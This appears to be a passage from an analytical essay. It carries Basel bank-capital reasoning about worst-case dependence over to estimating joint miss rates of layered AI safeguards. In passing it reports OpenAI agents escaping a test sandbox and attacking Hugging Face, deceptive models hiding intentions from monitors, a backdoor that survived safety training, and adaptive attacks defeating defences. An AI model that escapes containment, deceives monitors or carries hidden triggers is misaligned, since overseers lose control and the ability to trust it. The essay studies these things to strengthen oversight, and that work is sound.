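A bank that holds 245, the full sum for its eight categories, could run out in 0.35% of years, 3.5 times as often as intended. After a 30% deduction, it could run out in 0.7% of years. With d categories, a bank that holds the full sum could run out up to 4(d − 1)/d times as often as intended, which is 2 times for two categories and always less than 4. For losses like these, adding therefore doesn't cover the worst case, but the error is limited.

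### How the rearrangement algorithm works

For categories with different distributions, researchers search for the worst case with the rearrangement algorithm. Puccetti and Rüschendorf published a first version in 2012, and Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf developed it for bank portfolios in *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (2013).

Suppose a bank has three categories, A, B and C. Over 3,000 years, each loses 10, 20 and 60 million dollars in its three worst years and less than 10 million in every other year. The three years with the largest total losses make up 0.1% of all years, so the bank needs capital equal to the smallest of those three totals.

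The algorithm writes each category's losses in a column, with one row for each bad year. It then reorders one column at a time, putting that column's largest loss in the row where the other columns have the smallest total, its second largest in the row with the next smallest total, and so on. Each column keeps the same losses, so only the dependence between categories changes.

| Bad year | Perfect step (A + B + C) | After reordering A | After reordering B | After reordering A again |
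|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 60 + 10 + 10 = 80 | 60 + 20 + 10 = 90 | 60 + 20 + 10 = 90 |
| 2 | 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 | 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 | 20 + 60 + 20 = 100 | 10 + 60 + 20 = 90 |
| 3 | 60 + 60 + 60 = 180 | 10 + 60 + 60 = 130 | 10 + 10 + 60 = 80 | 20 + 10 + 60 = 90 |
| Smallest total | 30 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

Column C needs no reordering. The required capital rises from 30 to 90 million dollars, although no category has become riskier. The three totals always add up to 270, so the smallest cannot exceed 90.

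The expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years. In the example it is 30 for each of the three categories, or 90 in total. In general, the sum of the expected shortfalls is an upper limit on the worst-case value at risk. For the eight heavy-tailed categories that limit is 498, about 7% above the true worst case of 465.

In practice, the columns contain thousands of rows. The algorithm stops when reordering no longer improves the result, though a better arrangement may still exist. *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (2015) identifies numerical problems in such calculations and introduces an adaptive version of the algorithm.

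### A real bank

Aas and Puccetti (2014), in *Bounds on total economic capital*, applied the algorithm to DNB, Norway's largest bank. DNB faces six types of risk, including credit risk, market risk and the risks of its life insurance company. To keep its AA credit rating, it wants enough capital to cover its losses in all but 0.03% of years. It joins the six loss distributions with a copula chosen by experts, because it has no joint data to estimate one from.

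| Assumption about dependence | Capital needed, billion kroner |
|---|---|
| Best case | 62.2 |
| Independence | 66.2 |
| DNB's own copula | 77.9 |
| Perfect step (adding) | 93.8 |
| Worst case | 105.9 |

DNB's figure is 17% below the sum, and the worst case is 13% above it. The range is much narrower than for the eight equal categories because credit risk alone requires 61.9 billion under any assumption about dependence.

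The ratio of the worst case to the sum also depends on how heavy the tails are. With very many similar categories, it approaches the ratio of expected shortfall to value at risk for a single category. At the 0.1% level, Embrechts and colleagues put this limit at 2.03 for the heavy-tailed losses above but only 1.14 for exponential losses, which have much thinner tails.

### What narrows the range

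For banks too, knowing that risks are uncorrelated or positively dependent hardly lowers the worst case. Aas and Puccetti expect that knowing the full dependence within some groups of risks, or the variance of the total, would lower it much more.

A limit on the variance works because a total that is usually ordinary but occasionally enormous has a large variance. If the total has mean m and standard deviation s, its value at risk at confidence level α is at most

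m + s × √(α/(1 − α)).

The variance helps less as α rises. At DNB's level of 99.97%, the square root in the formula is about 58. DNB's six risks have a combined mean of 9.0 billion kroner, so the formula gives a limit below the worst case of 105.9 billion only if the standard deviation of the total is below about 1.7 billion. The published statistics for credit risk imply that its standard deviation alone is at least about 3 billion. Unless other risks offset much of the credit risk, the variance would not improve DNB's bound. For the eight heavy-tailed categories, the formula gives no limit because their variance is infinite.

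Bernard and Vanduffel propose relying on a fitted model only where there are enough data. They divide the possible combinations of losses into a region where the analyst trusts the model and a region where any dependence is allowed. The range of possible risk figures shrinks to a single figure if the analyst trusts the model everywhere, and widens to the full range allowed by the separate loss distributions if the analyst trusts it nowhere. The method is limited because the untrusted region usually includes the extreme losses that determine the capital.

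Models that agree on ordinary losses can still disagree on extreme ones. Bernard and Vanduffel cite a comparison of two credit risk models with the same exposures, default probabilities and correlations. Because the models used different copulas, their values at risk at the 99.5% level could differ by a factor of up to 15.

### Why the rule stopped at the sum

The Basel text gives no reason for choosing the sum over the worst case. Part of the reason is probably that mathematicians had solved the problem for two losses by the early 1980s, but the rearrangement algorithm for many different losses appeared years after Basel II. Another likely reason is that the worst case would have required almost twice as much capital from a bank with the eight heavy-tailed categories.

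The worst case may also be implausible. It requires large losses to offset one another so closely that every bad year is about equally bad, whereas a financial crisis or a war tends to make many losses large at once. Embrechts and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out which kinds of dependence produce totals between 245 and 465.

The total can exceed the sum even when the categories are independent, if losses have such heavy tails that their average is infinite. For example, if the chance of a loss above x falls in proportion to 1/√x, two independent categories need about four times the capital of one, which is twice what the addition rule gives. Studies of operational losses have found tails this heavy in some data.

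Whether adding is cautious enough also depends on which risk measure regulators use. With expected shortfall, adding gives the true worst case, because the total's expected shortfall can equal the sum of the individual ones but never exceed it. In 2013 the Basel Committee proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall for market risk. Aas and Puccetti deliberately leave open how much extra capital, if any, a bank should hold to allow for not knowing the dependence between its risks.

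### Carrying the rule over to AI safeguards

The Basel rule gave a bank no credit for diversification until the bank had justified it. A similar rule for redundant AI safeguards would treat a stack as no better than its best layer until the developer has evidence on joint failures. Basel also required correlations to hold under stress, which matters for safeguards too because layers that seldom fail together on ordinary traffic may do so under attack.

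Perfect step is the worst case only for redundant layers, and it is the best case for a series structure. A majority vote is more like the bank's problem. With the care robot's three miss rates, perfect step gives a majority vote a miss rate of 8%, below the worst case of 11.5%. A regulator who copied the banks' assumption without checking the structure of the stack could set a default that is not cautious.

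If banks must prove diversification, someone must also be able to check the proof. Embrechts and colleagues quote a US Senate report on JPMorgan Chase. The bank approved a new value-at-risk model that halved the reported risk of a credit portfolio, which hid how much the portfolio itself had changed.

Banks have data that AI developers mostly lack. The Basel rules required at least five years of a bank's own loss records, or three when it first adopted the approach, along with data from other banks. But five years of records provide little evidence about a loss expected once in 1,000 years. A former employee of the British bank HBOS told a parliamentary commission that an outside adviser had estimated that one event would happen once in 100,000 years. The bank submitted a figure of once in 10,000 years, and the event happened a year and a half later.

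A bank usually notices when money is missing, but a harmful answer that gets past every safeguard may leave no record. But an AI developer can run thousands of harmful cases through all its layers in a short time, while a bank cannot gather years of loss data that quickly. It is therefore easier for a developer to show that its layers seldom fail together, at least on the kinds of cases it has tested, than for a bank to show that its losses seldom happen together.

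## Should worst-case dependence be the default for AI safeguard stacks?

An assessor may know how often each layer of a redundant stack misses harmful cases but have no data on how often the layers miss the same ones. The assessor must still estimate the joint miss rate before someone decides whether to deploy the system. If a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and a monitor misses 10%, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5%.

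Under worst-case dependence, the assessor assumes that the whole stack has a miss rate of 5%, the same as its better layer. The assessor gives the monitor no credit until someone shows that it stops requests the classifier lets through. Similarly, banks under the Basel rules had to add up their risks until they justified a reduction.

This figure is not a forecast. The assessor may believe that the two layers together miss about 1% and still refuse to base a deployment on that belief. But the product of the miss rates, 0.5%, is hard to defend even as a forecast. An assessor who is 90% sure that the layers are independent, and sees a 10% chance that the monitor misses everything the classifier does, should expect a joint miss rate of 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%, with more than half of that coming from the 10% chance.

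### What developers and regulators say now

Developers endorse layering in general terms. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI writes that "if one layer fails, others help prevent harm". During training, it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what the model can reach. As more people gain access to the model, alignment and system-level controls matter more. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates "whether the combined protections are sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access.

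That phrase rightly makes the whole stack the subject of evaluation. But two assessors could apply it to the classifier and monitor above and reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten if one multiplies the miss rates and the other assumes worst-case dependence.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its containment. These attempts test the safeguards in combination, so they can produce evidence about whether the layers fail together, which testing each layer separately cannot.

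OpenAI adds that a monitor works better when a model reveals its intentions in its written reasoning. A model that hid its intentions could therefore defeat both the alignment training and the monitor, so those two layers have at least one possible common cause of failure.

OpenAI's formal rules may still change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities.

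OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry has used them since 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks too, but find much of the work on AI weaker than the safety-case practice it borrows from. One published example supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence alone, and gives no argument connecting the two. Such an argument matters even more for a stack of safeguards, because separate test results can't establish a joint miss rate without an argument about dependence.

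Public guidance doesn't specify the arithmetic either. *R-BED* says that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework and the international standard for AI management define what an organisation should achieve, but not how to get from a test result to a decision. US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026, but a footnote in the new version excludes generative and agentic AI. Eslamimehr cites the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 not to deploy a system if they cannot sufficiently mitigate its risks. Like OpenAI's "sufficient", the word "sufficiently" doesn't specify how to calculate whether the risk is low enough.

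*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of safeguards for government chatbots and describes the chance of an attack passing all of them as "the product of each layer's individual failure probability". Patil claims that layering can make successful attacks 10 to 100 times rarer, even after allowing for correlated failures. In a simulation with four of the layers, 27% of attack scenarios got through. Four independent layers would let 27% through only if each missed, on average, 72% of the attacks.

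### The case for starting from the worst case

The worst-case figure requires no assumption about dependence. Any lower figure depends on a claim about how the monitor performs on inputs the classifier misses, and the assessor has no data on that.

A worst-case default also leaves the job of measuring dependence to the developer, which owns the layers and can run the same requests through both, while an outside assessor often cannot. If the default were independence, a developer that suspected a large overlap in the layers' failures would have a reason not to test for it, because a joint test would probably raise its risk figure. Under a worst-case default, a joint test can only lower the figure, apart from sampling error, so the developer gains nothing by skipping it.

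*R-BED* has the most explicit version of this rule, with a Fréchet interval for any two controls not shown to be independent. Assessors either record an upper limit on the remaining risk or openly decline to estimate it, and they never record it as zero. A control gets no credit against a serious harm, even if it looks sound on paper, until someone has measured its effect against limits fixed in advance. Human review counts only if the reviewers catch planted errors at a realistic workload. Vishal Srivastava, who wrote the framework, admits that the Fréchet bounds are wide and that nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

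Evidence that AI safeguards share weaknesses also favours assuming worst-case dependence by default. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques with seven general conditions under which they might fail. The counts below come from their table.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the answers against written principles | 6 |
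| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed model explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger model learns from the results | 2 |

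The first three techniques all fit into today's standard training process, and they share five conditions:

- AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- The model starts pretending to be aligned early in its training.
- Retraining on a narrow task makes the model misbehave in general.
- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- The model generalises from its training in dangerous ways.

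Debate and representation engineering share only the last of these conditions, so Dung and Mai suggest combining them. But that condition affects six of the seven techniques.

Conditions such as deception apply to a model in every case, unlike an oddly encoded request, which makes two classifiers err together only on that request. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a model is deceptive and that the three standard techniques all fail if it is. Adding a fourth technique of the same kind would not reduce that 3% risk. Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem either, because a deceptive model would behave well during them.

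Some of this has already happened in a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which Dung and Mai cite. Feedback training, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training together failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

The comparison is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and its authors call it exploratory. A technique counts as prone to a condition if it has a non-negligible chance of failing under it, so two techniques prone to the same condition need not fail together. The table and text also disagree in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, while the text suggests it may be prone to both. The comparison also covers only ways of building a safe model. Evidence of overlap among the classifiers and monitors placed around a model comes from measurements such as Yang's.

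Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a shared weakness of that second kind in self-driving cars. A safety system may check the car's planned actions using the car's own picture of the road. If that picture leaves out a pedestrian, the safety system cannot protect them. An AI monitor that reads only an agent's own summary of its actions has the same flaw.

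### What would count as proof?

*R-BED* lists separate code, data, vendors and causes of failure as evidence of independence. It treats two controls as possibly correlated until a test with both degraded shows otherwise. The measurements by Yang and by Bhardwaj and colleagues showed that having separate vendors is weak evidence of independence for AI layers.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible test can validate independence. They call it simplistic to multiply two failure rates of one in 10,000 to get one in 100 million. Some situations are hard for every system, and they doubt that such situations become rare as one considers more systems. They accept that testing can give modest confidence in independence or reveal signs that it is absent.

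If they are right, a rule that requires proof of independence before lifting the default would almost never lift it. Even Yang's rule filter and Opus, which failed together no more often than independence predicts, did not pass the formal test. To deserve credit, a developer only needs to show that the layers seldom fail together, which is much easier to test than independence.

*R-BED* includes a method for giving such partial credit. Testers cause the same kind of failure with a control switched off and then with it on, and count how often harm follows. In an invented example, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without the control and 1 of 80 with it. Judging by the raw rates, the control appears to prevent 96% of the harm. Comparing the upper limit of the second rate with the lower limit of the first supports a smaller but still substantial claim of 59%.

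### No reward for a second layer

The most serious objection to the default is that it can encourage developers to build less safe systems. Suppose a developer has only the classifier, which misses 5%, and can make one improvement. It could refine the classifier until it misses 4%, or add the monitor, which misses 10% but works on a different principle and fails independently. Adding the monitor would cut the true joint miss rate to 0.5%, while refining the classifier would leave the miss rate at 4%, eight times as high. Yet an assessor who applies the default would lower the risk figure only for the refined classifier.

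Dung and Mai recommend the reverse. They argue that research should often favour techniques that fail in different ways from the others, even over techniques that fail less often. Extra layers also cost money. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and a company that gets no credit for that expense may be tempted to cut it.

A developer can justify credit for the monitor with a fairly small test. If it runs 600 harmful requests through both layers and the joint miss rate is 0.5%, it should expect about three joint misses. With three misses, the 95% upper limit would be about 1.3%, well below the 4% available from refining the classifier. Under the worst-case default, the developer can therefore claim credit for a second layer only after a joint test, and a different kind of layer is most likely to do well in that test.

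That reply fails for layers that guard against behavior developers can't reproduce for testing. A developer cannot sample 600 models that are secretly deceptive in the way a future model might be. Researchers can build substitutes, as Hubinger and colleagues did, but nobody knows how well these resemble the real thing. For these layers, a strict default does discourage variety, and the assessor needs another way to encourage it.

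Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants that have a control system to run the plant, a limitation system that intervenes if the plant drifts out of a safe range, and a shutdown system. Engineers claim very high reliability only for the shutdown system. The other two differ from each other in function and construction, and they make emergency shutdowns rarer. An assessor of AI systems could likewise require different kinds of layers as a condition of deployment without giving them any credit in the numerical risk estimate.

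### A test that every stack fails

If the threshold for catastrophic misuse is one success in 10,000 attempts, a stack meets it under the worst-case default only if one of its layers meets it alone. Showing that takes about 30,000 tests of the layer without a miss. Perhaps no current stack would qualify. If so, the rule would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and regulators may end up waiving it.

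Defenders of the default can answer that multiplying the layers' miss rates adds no evidence to the tests already run. If nobody can show that a stack meets the threshold, the regulator is better off knowing this and arguing openly about the threshold.

A developer can also change the system. *R-BED* does not let a developer deploy an unproven safeguard against a serious harm merely by limiting the number of users. The developer must name a control that works outside the model, has evidence behind it and blocks the harmful pathway. In an invented example, a customer-service agent can issue refunds, but a check on the company's server rejects any refund above a set amount, whatever the model has written. After 25 forced attempts with no unauthorised refund, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, above the 10% allowed for a trial. A separate team then makes 60 attempts, also with no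 unauthorised refund. The upper bound from those attempts is 6.0%, so the company can rely on the check for a limited trial.

This works for refunds because a simple program can compare two numbers, but no such program can decide whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone make a weapon. For that kind of harm, the objection still largely holds, and an assessor may have to report that no one can currently show compliance with a very strict threshold.

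A worst-case default should stay open to revision rather than become a fixed standard. Safety cases come from a tradition in which regulators set goals and developers argue how they have met them. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn such arguments into hard rules. Their criticism would apply to a worst-case risk estimate that no evidence could change, but much less to one that developers could lower by testing the safeguards together.

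### How often do layers fail together completely?

Critics can fairly say that total overlap is rare. In a 2026 study by McDonnell and colleagues, cited by Bhardwaj and colleagues, three simple learning programs sorted intrusion alerts and hospital data. Their joint error rate was 3.5 times what independence predicts. That is serious, but it can still be far below the worst case. Assuming the worst case for Yang's rule filter and Opus would have overstated their joint risk almost ninefold.

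But some pairs come close to the worst case, such as Opus and Sonnet, which shared 53 of a possible 61 misses, and the pairs of jailbreak defences that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled. The worst case is roughly right for some stacks and far too pessimistic for others, and an assessor cannot work out which kind a given stack is from the separate miss rates alone.

As layers improve, shared causes may also account for more of the failures that remain, as they do with reactor components. The true risk would then be closer to the worst case, and assuming independence would be most misleading for the strongest stacks, the ones developers want to use for the most dangerous capabilities.

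### Wrong miss rates defeat every rule

A worst-case dependence bound allows for any dependence between the layers, but it still assumes that each layer's miss rate is accurate. If the classifier misses 5% of the requests in a test but 30% of those that attackers send, the joint miss rate in use can be far above 5%. An assessor who calls 5% "the worst case" without stating this assumption may give a false sense of safety.

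Defences can miss far more attacks than their developers' tests suggest. Patil cites a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who attacked 12 defences, most of which had let through almost no attacks in those tests. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, the success rate rose above 90%. If two layers each miss 90% of adapted attacks, at least 80% get past both, whatever the dependence between the layers. An assessor who relied on the original tests would have put the worst case near zero.

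The miss rate can rise even if no one adapts the attacks. Patil's four layers missed 30% of a set of scenarios written for the project but 53% of the corresponding scenarios from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A bound based on the first set would have been too low for the second.

Underestimating miss rates causes a larger proportional error when the layers are assumed to be independent. If both layers miss twice as many requests in use as in testing, the worst-case figure for the classifier and monitor doubles from 5% to 10%, while the product of their miss rates quadruples from 0.5% to 2%. But choosing a different rule for combining miss rates does not correct the rates themselves.

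One remedy is to accept that some real cases will be unlike the tested ones and assume the worst for them. Eslamimehr does this when scoring the risk of a single request. The operator declares what share of the evidence might be wrong, and that share gets the worst possible score. If 10% of requests are of untested kinds, the limit for the classifier and monitor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%. The share is a judgement, but readers of the assessment can see and dispute it.

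### Six rules on one stack

Several rules derived in the sections on the Reactor Safety Study and on nuclear plant operators fall between independence and the worst case. The table applies them to the classifier that misses 5% and the monitor that misses 10%.

| Rule | What the assessor must supply | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Nothing more | 0.5% |
| THERP, low dependence | A judgement of the level | 0.7% or 1.0% |
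| THERP, moderate dependence | A judgement of the level | 1.1% or 1.9% |
| THERP, high dependence | A judgement of the level | 2.8% or 5.3% |
| Common-cause floor | The frequency of the common cause, here 1% | 1.5% |
| Square root | Nothing more | 1.6% |
| Measured joint data | 12 joint misses in 1,000 shared tests | 1.9% (95% upper limit) |
| Worst case | Nothing more | 5% |

Each THERP level has two figures because the result depends on the order of the layers. With the monitor first, the high-dependence figure exceeds the worst case. The common-cause floor also exceeds it if the common cause occurs in more than about 4.5% of cases.

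The square root can be up to about 3.2 times too low for this stack, and up to ten times too low for layers that miss 0.5% and 1%. It therefore gives less protection against underestimating the risk when a developer claims lower miss rates.

Suppose the developer may deploy if the joint miss rate is below 2%. The estimates from independence, the square root, the 1% common-cause floor and the two lower THERP levels would all fall below that limit. If both layers are AI judges whose misses correlate as strongly as those of Yang's typical pair, with a phi between 0.34 and 0.43, the true joint rate would be 2.7% to 3.3%, and approval based on any of those estimates would be wrong. If one layer were instead a rule filter with a phi near zero, the joint rate would be about 0.5%, and the worst-case bound would block a stack that meets the threshold.

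A THERP level can reflect this difference if the assessor knows about it. "High" for the two judges gives 2.8% with the classifier's rate first, and "zero" for the filter and judge gives 0.5%, both close to the right answer. But the assessor would be choosing those levels after reading Yang's measurements. Without those measurements, an assessor might have rated two judges from different companies as "low".

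The joint test distinguishes the two pairs without any such judgement. If both safeguards in each pair saw the same 1,000 requests, the two judges would both miss about 30, and the filter and judge would both miss about five. The first result would stop the deployment and the second would allow it, with an upper limit of about 1.1% on the joint miss rate. The test requests still need to resemble those that attackers will send.

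If testers watch the results come in and stop as soon as the figures look good, the usual limits are too optimistic. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a certificate that stays valid whenever the tester stops and does not assume the results are independent. In their trials, it wrongly certified a system less than 5% of the time.

Worst-case dependence is therefore a reasonable default for a deployment decision, as long as developers can use joint evidence to lower the resulting bound in steps, without having to demonstrate independence. The square root, the THERP levels and the common-cause floor are better suited to planning, such as guessing how many shared tests a stack will need. A developer who gets 1.6% instead of 5% only by choosing a different formula has not yet given the assessor a reason to use the lower figure.
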